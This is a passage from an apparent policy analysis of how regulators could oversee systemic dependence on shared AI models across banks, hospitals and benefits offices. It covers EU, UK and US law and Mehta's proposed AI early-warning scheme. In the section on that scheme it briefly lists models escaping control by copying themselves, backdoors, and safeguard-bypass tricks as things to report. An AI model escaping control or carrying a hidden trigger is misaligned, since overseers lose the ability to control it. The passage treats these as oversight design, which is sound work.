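Breeden left the Financial Policy Committee's latest assessment for its report due on 7 July. She mentioned the committee's April warning about the growing debt used to finance AI infrastructure, but that warning concerns a financial risk rather than dependence on AI.

### What American bank regulators can reach

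American regulators have an older power. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as though the bank were doing the work itself. Congress had tasks such as cheque processing and bookkeeping in mind, but the law might also cover a developer whose model processes loan applications. The law does not cover the developer's work for hospitals. The Financial Stability Oversight Council cannot fill that gap by putting an AI developer under the Fed's supervision, because its power over individual companies is limited to financial firms.

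In April 2026, the Fed and two other federal bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. They left out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers a traditional statistical formula that scores a loan application, but not a language model that reads the same application and recommends a decision. Banks still have a general duty to manage their risks, and examiners can still ask about language models. But examiners have no agreed set of questions, which makes it harder to compare banks.

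Even guidance that covered generative AI would mostly improve each bank's checks on its own models. None of these American powers provides a count of the banks that use the same model.

### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

Financial authorities reach AI developers as suppliers to banks, while the EU's AI Act applies to developers directly, whatever industry their customers are in. The Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but defines it differently from financial law. Since 2010, EU financial law has defined systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models (those that can perform many kinds of task), has a significant effect on the EU market or on society, and can spread widely through the products that use these models.

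"High-impact" means at least as capable as the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10^25 elementary calculations. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that this definition is too narrow. They see no reason why large-scale discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They also warn that the threshold may miss smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure, while covering large models that few people rely on.

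Suppose one developer uses 5 × 10^25 calculations to train a model for 300 research groups. Another uses 4 × 10^24 to train a cheaper model that 40 banks and 200 hospitals adopt. The law presumes systemic risk only in the first model, although the second would do more harm if it failed.

The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its reach, but the law presumes a large reach only when the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The 240 institutions would be far below that number. Counting business users also gives a hospital no more weight than a games studio. Hacker and colleagues add that these broader criteria still serve a definition that covers only the most advanced models.

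They think the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, identifies systemic risk better. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology they run on. Those companies must assess and reduce risks in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, public debate and elections, and the well-being of minors and the public. Under this approach, the risk comes from a service's position in society, which is closer to what "systemic risk" means in finance.

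For dependence, though, the Digital Services Act covers the wrong companies, because a model that a bank calls from its own software is not a platform or a search engine. None of the law's four areas covers a bank that can no longer process loans. The law also lacks a core definition of systemic risk, and Hacker and colleagues cite critics who fear that this leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms.

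Their own framework comes closer. It separates failures of a single widely adopted model from failures of several models that go wrong together, and adds two levels for AI built into platforms and into institutions such as courts or banks. Its other criteria are whether the harm is large, collective, hard to reverse and likely to spread. A regulator could use these criteria to select the cheap model in the example. They would be harder to write into law than a threshold for the number of calculations, because a developer can work out that number before releasing a model, but nobody can measure dependence on the model until people use it.

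The AI Act was also written with a different danger in mind. Its voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply, names four risks they should always assess: loss of control over AI, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers are also supposed to look for other systemic risks, which could include dependence, but a company has little reason to report that its customers cannot leave.

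### Powers over developers and tests of their models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and require developers to reduce a systemic risk. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No financial regulator has comparable powers over AI developers.

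To learn about dependence, the AI Office could ask each large developer how many banks, hospitals and public offices use its models for essential work. The developers could answer only in part, since they often sell through cloud companies and software vendors. The AI Office's most drastic power, withdrawing a model, suits a dangerous model much better than an indispensable one. Withdrawal would end the danger posed by a model that helps people build weapons. But if two hundred hospitals used a model to sort referrals, withdrawing it would stop the sorting at all of them, unless the AI Office gave them time to prepare.

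Britain and the United States rely on voluntary testing. The UK AI Security Institute examines advanced models, often before release, but cannot force a developer to give it access or delay a launch. Its work can still help financial authorities: Breeden cited its finding that AI agents had made a "step change" in cyber capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, runs similar voluntary tests, with an emphasis on cyber, biological and chemical threats. Both bodies mainly study what one model can do, and testing a model before release cannot show how many hospitals will depend on it three years later.

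In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could help reduce one cause of joint failure by asking a developer how it warns customers before changing a model, but would have no reason to ask whether those customers could cope without the model.

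### When a shared model gets worse

Suppose the forty banks and two hundred hospitals are all British, and a benefits office uses the same model to check claims. The model's developer is not on the Treasury's list. The developer replaces the model with a version that costs less to run. The new version works well in most tests but tends to overlook facts near the end of long documents. Banks refuse loans to some applicants because it misses their second income, hospitals put some urgent referrals in the routine queue, and the benefits office rejects some claims as incomplete when no page is missing. The share of wrong results rises from 2% to 5%, but no alarm goes off because the model is still running.

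A careful bank has staff recheck 100 random decisions a week. It used to find two errors on average and now finds about five. But even with the old model, the chance of finding five or more in a given week was

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{100}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{100-k}\approx 5\%$$

A week this bad would have happened about once in twenty weeks with the old model, so a manager could easily dismiss the first one as bad luck. After four weeks, the bank would typically have found 20 errors instead of the eight expected from the old model, and would know something was wrong.

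If all forty banks did the same checks and sent the results to one authority, the authority would see about 200 errors in the first week instead of the usual 80. A jump that large would almost never happen by chance. The authority could then warn everyone three weeks before most banks were sure of the problem themselves. But this only works if banks report small errors along with the name of the model, and British banks have no general duty to do so.

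In Britain, different bodies would deal with each part of the problem.

| Affected organisation | Who would probably notice first | Who could order it to change | Specialist regulator with power over the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its own staff | Prudential Regulation Authority and FCA | None, unless the Treasury designates the developer |
| Hospital in England | Doctors who see patients too late | Care Quality Commission | The medical devices regulator, if the referral tool counts as a medical device |
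| Benefits office | Claimants who appeal | Ministers | None |

Even when the referral tool is a medical device, the regulator would normally deal with the company that built the tool, which may not have developed the underlying model. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as health care. The bill is mainly about the security and continuity of computer systems, so it might not apply when a model runs normally but gives worse answers.

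The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has authority over all three kinds of organisation. It could investigate whether they use inaccurate personal data or make unfair automated decisions, and order them to stop. It might also have some power over the developer, depending on how the developer handled the data. But its job is to protect people's data, and it would probably begin with complaints, one organisation at a time.

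The developer and the hospital would know the most about the problem, but each would know only part of it. The developer would know that it had changed the model, and the hospital would know that patients were arriving late. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may never hear about the limitations. Companies may also keep what they know confidential. Reed and colleagues, whose research project Microsoft funds, would keep the main responsibility with the regulated user but give developers a share that matches their knowledge and control.

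An ordinary outage would be easier to notice. When Google Cloud failed for hours in October 2026, financial firms in several European countries knew at once. DORA requires EU firms to report major technology incidents, and they reported 3,383 in 2025. About 29% of these came from failures at third-party providers (Mondaq, *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, 2026). But an incident counts as major only if it has a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions (National Law Review, *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*, 2026). A bank whose error rate has risen from 2% to 5% may not think it has had an incident.

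If the same thing happened in the EU, the AI Office could question the developer and might be able to order a remedy. It would first have to show that the developer had broken a rule or that the model posed a systemic risk, which would be difficult for a cheap model below the threshold. The AI Act's duties to monitor AI used for credit scoring, emergency triage and public benefits do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, bank regulators could examine the developer's services to banks, and the Food and Drug Administration could look at medical devices, but many benefits offices belong to the states.

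The developer would probably be the first to fix the problem, because it does not want to lose customers. It could restore the old version within hours if it had kept that version running. Many developers let business customers stay on the same version for a while, which would delay the damage until the old version was retired.

A quick repair is harder if the developer changed the model because of a shortage of computing power, since it might have enough capacity to restore the old version for only half of its customers. A health regulator would want hospitals to come first and a financial regulator would want the same for banks, but no British regulator has the job of choosing between them. The developer would choose, and it might well start with the customers that pay the most.

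## How far the lessons of finance carry over to AI

A government could create a regulator to decide who comes first when a shared model fails, and to prepare for that day. The usual argument for doing so is an inference from finance:

1. Dedicated authorities have dealt with slow-building financial risk better than interest rates have.
2. Dependence on AI is like that risk in the respects that matter.
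3. Dependence on AI therefore needs dedicated authorities too.

The claim about finance has fair support. Raising interest rates during credit booms tended to set off crises, while supervisors and mortgage limits restrained risky lending. However, nobody has shown directly that these measures prevent crises. The claim that AI is similar is harder to defend.

In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD, Paech and Cohen argue that regulating digital technology broadly resembles regulating finance. They draw on eighteen case studies from the 2008 crisis and the later growth of digital finance, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). They find that in both fields, regulators know less than the firms, struggle to recognise systemic risk, and have to adapt their rules as the industry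 changes. Regulators also find it hard to enforce rules and to coordinate across borders, and when they act late, bad practices become entrenched. Paech and Cohen conclude that governing digital technology will take resources on the scale of the reforms after 2008.

Financial and AI regulators face similar difficulties, but this doesn't show that the same remedies would work for both. Drug regulators also know less than the companies they oversee and have to coordinate across borders, yet those difficulties are not a reason to require a capital buffer for medicines.

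The failure of interest rates to control financial risk is a weak guide to how a tax on AI use would perform. Higher rates can trigger a crisis by making existing debts harder to repay, whereas a tax on AI use would make a hospital's model more expensive without making it more likely to fail. The case against such a tax has to rest on its own defects, such as leaving the share of work that runs on the leading model unchanged.

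### No balance sheet to audit

A bank's accounts have to add up. If it has £100 of assets and owes £92, its capital is £8, so a manager who hides a bad loan has to falsify something else as well. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes bank-style rules for AI companies but concedes that auditors have no such equation for checking AI capability. They have none for checking dependence on AI either. If a hospital wrongly claimed that its staff could sort referrals by hand for a week, no other figure in its records would contradict the claim.

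This weakens the case for supervisors, because they would have less to examine, and also for general levers, because setting a tax rate requires an estimate of total dependence.

A supervisor could watch what an AI system does instead of inspecting how it works. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, point out that banks now rent models that change often and that neither the bank nor its regulator can fully examine. They would require AI deployments to be observable, attributable and reversible, so that a bank can see the results, trace them to a cause and undo them.

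In one example, a bank's model decides which overdue borrowers get a phone call from an employee and which get a text message. The bank records the model version behind each decision and keeps a small share of accounts on the previous method. If one group of borrowers starts to receive fewer calls and repay less, the bank can trace the gap to a model version and switch back the same day.

Requiring reversibility comes close to testing for dependence directly, because a bank that cannot switch back to an earlier model fails the requirement. But a bank that can return to last month's model may still be unable to work without any model. To find out, a supervisor would have to require employees to handle some of the accounts themselves.

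Records of past decisions can also be misleading. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI is least reliable in unprecedented situations, when decisions matter most. Records from five quiet years would contain few such situations. Banks' balance sheets have a similar weakness. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital looked healthy shortly before it failed, so the lack of a balance sheet to inspect would be less of a handicap for AI supervisors than one might expect.

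### Faster change

Mehta observes that AI capability changes over weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement they never finished, and an AI developer could replace its leading model in that time.

Failures may also be faster. Danielsson and Uthemann model investors who decide whether to run, by selling or withdrawing their money, or to stay. The financial system has a strength θ, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds it. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis. A share μ of the investors are AI systems, which always get their money out when they run. Humans are slower and succeed only with probability *p*. A crisis then occurs whenever θ is below

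$$\theta^{*} = \frac{c}{b}\,\bigl[(1-\mu)\,p + \mu\bigr]$$

Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 if all investors are human and 0.40 if half are AI systems, so a financial system with a strength of 0.35 would be safe in the first case but have a crisis in the second. This result follows from the assumption that AI systems get out faster than humans, so it explains how speed could make markets fragile but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

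In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the same two economists warn that crises that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. They also doubt that supervisors can control AI through penalties, because penalties do not deter an algorithm. That doubt seems overstated, since the bank using the algorithm still wants to avoid fines. But fines work less well if the bank cannot explain or predict what its AI does.

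Speed is a smaller problem for overseeing dependence, because dependence grows much more slowly than capability. A developer can release a model in a day, but a hospital takes years to lose the staff who could work without it, which gives a supervisor time to act. Speed becomes a problem when the model fails, because no committee can meet in time. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to set up crisis facilities that start automatically. For a hospital, the equivalent would be software that switches to a second model without waiting for a decision.

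Speed is a bigger problem for general policy levers than for dedicated supervisors. A legislature may need months to change a tax rate, the change would take years to affect dependence on AI, and no tax rate can help during an outage.

### Growth without a clear cycle

The countercyclical buffer is designed for a cycle of booms and crises. AI use among EU companies has risen in each of the few years on record, so an authority has no long-run trend to compare current use with and no downturn in which to relax a rule.

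If dependence on AI only grows, that counts mainly against general levers. A central bank raises interest rates expecting to lower them later, and judges both moves against a neutral rate. A tax to restrain dependence on AI might only go up, and nobody knows what a neutral level of dependence would be. A supervisor can avoid this problem by setting a fixed standard, such as requiring every hospital to be able to work for a week without its model.

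Mehta replies that AI capability does have a rhythm of surges and slowdowns. He would tighten rules during surges and relax them during slowdowns. But this could relax the rules just when dependence is growing fastest, because hospitals have time to build the best model into more of their work when it hardly changes for a year.

### A few developers and every sector

Finance has thousands of lenders in one sector, whereas a few AI developers serve all sectors. Relying on a shared supplier is risky even without AI. Juneja and Sane describe a ransomware attack on one technology provider in India that cut roughly 300 cooperative and regional rural banks off from the payments network. Supervising that provider would have been far less work than checking the backup plans of 300 small banks.

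Having few AI developers strengthens the case for supervising them directly and weakens the case for a general policy lever, except over models that firms download and run themselves. It also weakens the case for giving financial authorities the job, because they don't oversee other users of AI, such as hospitals.

Many governments have a regulator for the electricity grid, and an AI authority could similarly oversee the supply of AI while health and bank regulators oversaw its use. This split would address the objection that no government has a single regulator for everything that uses electricity, and that health regulators know best what an outage would do to patients.

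It is harder to decide what such an authority should aim for. Paech notes in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that financial supervisors could at least agree on stability as a goal after 2008. Digital regulators have no such shared goal, because governments disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. A narrow mandate to keep essential services running would avoid most of these disputes, but it would leave open who gets scarce computing power first.

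### No lender of last resort

When a sound bank runs out of cash, the central bank can create money and lend it, but no authority can create a working model or a trained nurse overnight. Mehta accepts that AI has no equivalent to emergency lending, and he thinks this makes preparation more important.

The difficulty of cleaning up after an AI failure counts heavily against general levers. Defenders of "cleaning up" after a financial boom could rely on rapid interest rate cuts, but cutting a tax on AI during an outage would not restart anything. Supervisors' mistakes would do more damage than in finance, which makes careful supervision more valuable, but supervisors would also have fewer ways to help once a model had failed.

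Planning can replace some of what is missing. Paech contrasts the improvised handling of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the fairly orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank, for which authorities had procedures ready. An AI authority could require a developer to keep its previous model version ready to run, and to leave a working copy of the model with a third party in case the developer goes bankrupt. Someone would still need enough chips to run the copy, and the copy would not help if the model itself were faulty.

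The Bank of England worried that rescuing Northern Rock would encourage other banks to take risks. By the same reasoning, the lack of a rescuer may also make AI users more careful. A hospital that knows nobody can restore its model has a stronger reason to keep a substitute, provided its managers have considered the possibility of an outage.

### Mehta's early warning system

The five differences weaken the case for copying the formulas of bank regulation more than the case for having a supervisor. Mehta makes the fullest attempt to copy them, basing his system on the international Basel rules for banks. It would first cover AI that developers use inside their own laboratories for research, testing and production, leaving public deployment for a later phase. Developers often use their most capable models internally before release, and existing law mostly applies at release. Nobody has tested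 the system, and all its thresholds are illustrative.

One part is a reporting system, meant to ensure that someone acts on a discovery. Laboratory staff, outside researchers and government testers would report four kinds of problem to a government coordinator:

- dangerous abilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons
- signs that a model is escaping control, for instance by copying itself elsewhere
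- security breaches, such as theft of a model
- hidden faults in a model's behaviour, such as a backdoor (a secret trigger for harmful behaviour)

The coordinator would sort the reports by severity and send each to a group of specialists independent of the laboratory concerned. The groups would have agreed in advance on responses, such as disconnecting a system from the network or revoking access to it. For the United States, Mehta suggests that two parts of the Commerce Department share the coordinator's job, but neither has the legal power to demand reports.

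The coordinator would also look for problems that several laboratories share. It would raise an alarm if the same trick for bypassing safeguards worked at two of them within one reporting period, a pattern no single laboratory could notice. Mehta acknowledges that banking needed decades of reporting before regulators could measure such connections.

### Scoring one model

The other part of the system sets safeguards according to risk, as bank rules set capital according to the riskiness of loans. Its main score is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), which estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

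$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

*C* is the amount of computation used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 matches the most autonomous model in the industry for *A* and the most widely used one for *R*.

Mehta scores a hypothetical Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company. Training it took 3 × 10^26 calculations. The model has broad access to tools but cannot release code by itself, so he sets *A* at 0.70. Few people use it, but it writes to a system that feeds the company's products, so he sets *R* at 0.15. The score is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10^25.

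The company has only partly disclosed what the model can do, however, so *A* could be as high as 0.85 and *R* as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values to discourage secrecy. They give a score of about 6.4 × 10^25, which puts Model X above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. He attributes this placement to the partial disclosure of tool access. But even if the company proved that *A* was exactly 0.70, the score would still be about 5.3 × 10^25, so it would also have to resolve the uncertainty about reach to leave that tier.

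Two further scores determine how strict the safeguards should be. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who lack independence or full access. The company's own staff spent 1,200 hours on Model X, which count as 360. Including outside testers, the total is 1,680 hours before weighting and 588 after. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

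| Score | Model X | Threshold for the strictest tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 or more | In the strictest tier |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Alignment Robustness Score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Too inconsistent |

The company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and commission more outside tests. In the meantime, the company could not give the model more users or tools.

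### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta proposes an industry-wide Capability Surge Index, modeled on the credit-to-GDP gap used for banks. It would track how fast the combined ECAR of the most important laboratories has been rising. Two faster signals would supplement it: models crossing danger thresholds that developers declared in advance, and progress on standard tests of AI agents. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose whether to tighten the rules.

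Mehta admits that the index does not distinguish healthy progress from a reckless race, and says the credit gap has the same limitation. A more serious flaw comes from measuring reach relative to the leader. Suppose 20 hospitals use the leading model and 10 use its rival, so *R* is 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the rival. Three years later, 200 hospitals use the leader and 100 use the rival. *R* is unchanged for both, so the tenfold growth in use has not moved the index. A measure of build-up needs a fixed scale, though Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry.

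### Gaming and abuse by the state

Mehta thinks the most important structural weakness of his system is that companies could game it, improving their scores without reducing the risk. Banks have done this by choosing favourable assumptions when calculating the riskiness of their assets. The latest Basel rules limit how much they can gain this way. If the standard method gives a bank £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives £60 billion, the bank must use at least £72.5 billion. Mehta similarly wants standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties.

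In his own example, Model X's autonomy ranges from 0.55 to 0.85, and the top of that range gives a score 55% higher than the bottom, which suggests that much would remain open to argument. Standard tables would narrow the range only if trained evaluators agreed on how to apply them, and a pilot would have to test whether they do.

He also takes seriously the danger that the government will abuse the system. Officials could use safety reports to spy on what companies have built, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, demand backdoors, or punish companies that fall out of favour. Companies might join a voluntary scheme under one government, only for the next to make it compulsory and use it against them.

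Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on the use of the data, keeping the models themselves out of the reports, an oversight board, court review, and expiry of the scheme unless the legislature renews it. These should help where courts and legislatures are willing to confront the government, but would do little elsewhere. Mehta accepts that the safeguards reduce the risk but do not remove it.

### What a dependence score would need

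To measure dependence, Mehta's system would need a different score and reports from different organizations. A laboratory knows how it trained a model but not whether a hospital could manage without that model. Hospitals and banks would have to file the reports themselves and name the underlying model, even when they bought it as part of another company's software.

Training calculations would drop out of the score, since a cheap model can be as indispensable as an expensive one. One possible replacement is

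$$D = \sum_i h_i\,t_i$$

where *h* is the harm per day if organisation *i* loses the model and *t* is the number of days it needs to get a substitute working. If 200 hospitals would each suffer 5 units of harm a day for 10 days, *D* is 10,000. A model used by 300 research groups that would each suffer 0.1 units a day for 2 days scores 60, however much calculation its training took.

Adding up the hospitals' own estimates would give too low a figure. Each hospital might expect to hire temporary staff within 2 days, which makes *D* only 2,000. But if all 200 hospitals called the same agency, hiring might take 10 days, so someone would have to compare their plans.

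The safeguards would also change from isolating a model to requiring tested substitutes for it. An attacker who obtained the register would learn which model to disable for the greatest effect, so the authority would have to guard it closely.

### Supervisors assigned to one company

Some proposals rely more on supervisors' judgement than on formulas. Peter Wills's 2025 paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* recommends giving supervisors wide access to information and the power to block, delay, change or reverse the deployment of an advanced model. Supporters of dedicated continuous supervision would assign a permanent team to each leading developer. The team would read internal reports, meet staff regularly and investigate anything unusual without waiting for an annual inspection.

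In 2014, the Fed had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important American banks. Similar teams for AI would be expensive, but only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a government could afford one for each. A company can prepare for a fixed test more easily than for a team that can ask any question it likes. A permanent team could also monitor models in internal use, which inspections tied to product launches would miss.

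Close contact makes it easier for a company to win over its supervisors, who may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Bank regulators try to prevent this by rotating staff and by making them wait before they can join a company they supervised. A drawback of rotation in AI is that each new supervisor has to learn how a complicated company works.

For dependence, the bigger limitation is that a team inside a developer would not see what happens at the developer's customers. It could find out early that an update was coming and check whether the company would keep the old version running, but it would not see whether the hospitals still had staff who could sort referrals. Bank supervisors responded to a similar criticism after 2008 with more stress tests and more horizontal examinations. An AI supervisor could do the same from the start by asking every developer which essential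 services rely on its models.

### Why system-wide oversight is harder

Danielsson and Uthemann have studied which supervisory work AI could do for the authorities themselves, and their reasoning also explains why human officials find system-wide oversight difficult. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that firm-level supervisors have plenty of data, fairly stable rules and small penalties for error. System-wide authorities lack all of these advantages:

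- **Rare and unique events.** A typical OECD country is in a systemic financial crisis one year in 43, and each crisis has different details. Officials often learn which data they needed only afterwards.
- **Scattered data.** Authorities collect information separately and often cannot legally share it. In 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for the complex securities at the centre of the crisis.
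- **Changing behaviour.** Firms adapt to rules, so a pattern that an authority relies on tends to break down.
- **Unclear goals.** Everyone wants to prevent disaster, but what this requires depends on politics at the time.

Three of these problems would probably be at least as bad for AI. Data on hospitals and banks sit with different regulators, and the goals would span more sectors. Firms would also adapt to the rules. If an authority required a second supplier, some firms might sign a cheap contract with one and never test the backup.

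The rarity of crises is less of an obstacle in AI than in finance. An authority cannot start a bank run to see what happens, but it can ask ten hospitals to turn off a model for an afternoon. Small outages are also common enough to learn from, so officials would not have to wait 43 years for their first observation. A planned test cannot reveal everything, because staff prepare for it and other hospitals are still working normally.

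### Cochrane's case for waiting

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating AI in advance is a mistake. In a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, he argues that governments can respond to problems as they appear. Early aeroplanes were dangerous, he says, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. He would ask anyone proposing a rule to identify a market failure, show that the rule could fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail.

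Cochrane was criticising *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement signed by more than 200 economists. It warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, said that "we are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026). Cochrane finds it absurd that economists who admit they do not understand AI's effects demand that governments steer it.

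Most of his examples concern lost jobs and rules requiring approval before a model's release. He fears that officials who approve chatbots would censor them. That fear hardly applies to a rule that a hospital must keep a substitute, because such a rule gives no official a say over what a model may tell its users.

Correlated failure also meets the first part of his test. When an eleventh bank plans to use a staffing agency that can supply only ten banks, it makes the other banks' plans less reliable and pays nothing for doing so. Juneja and Sane similarly argue that no bank takes account of the correlated risk its choice of model adds to the system. Whether a rule could fix this at a reasonable cost is less certain, because nobody has tried one.

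Responding to problems as they appear works best when they appear early and separately. In the first decades of flight, each crash harmed a small number of people and taught other pilots something. A fault in a shared model would be more like every aircraft of one type losing power at once. Dependence on AI also gives few visible signs before it causes harm, so a government waiting for evidence of damage might see none until it was too late to train replacement staff. Paech adds that delay is never neutral, citing the EU's decision to exempt AI systems deployed before its postponed deadlines.

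Cochrane can answer that rules are hard to reverse too. He cites nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which he says governments held back for a generation because of vague fears. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* quotes an earlier essay in which Cochrane argues against Daron Acemoglu, who warns that disrupting complex social relations can have unforeseen consequences. Both economists want society to learn before it commits itself, but Acemoglu is worried about the technology and Cochrane about the rules.

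The better choice depends on which commitment is easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a duty to report which models hospitals use, and the main loss would be the time spent on paperwork. A cap on how many customers the leading model can have could do lasting harm by keeping the best tool from hospitals that need it. Cochrane's argument is therefore much stronger against caps and approval schemes than against reporting duties and drills.

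His warning about established companies deserves more attention from supporters of supervision. He suspects that developers who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Mehta would apply the strictest requirements only to the largest laboratories, which addresses the compliance costs for small ones. But banks might still prefer developers that an official supervisor had examined, and AI companies have already shown interest in joining the EU's oversight regime. If supervision becomes a mark of quality that small developers cannot get, more banks and hospitals could rely on the same few models.
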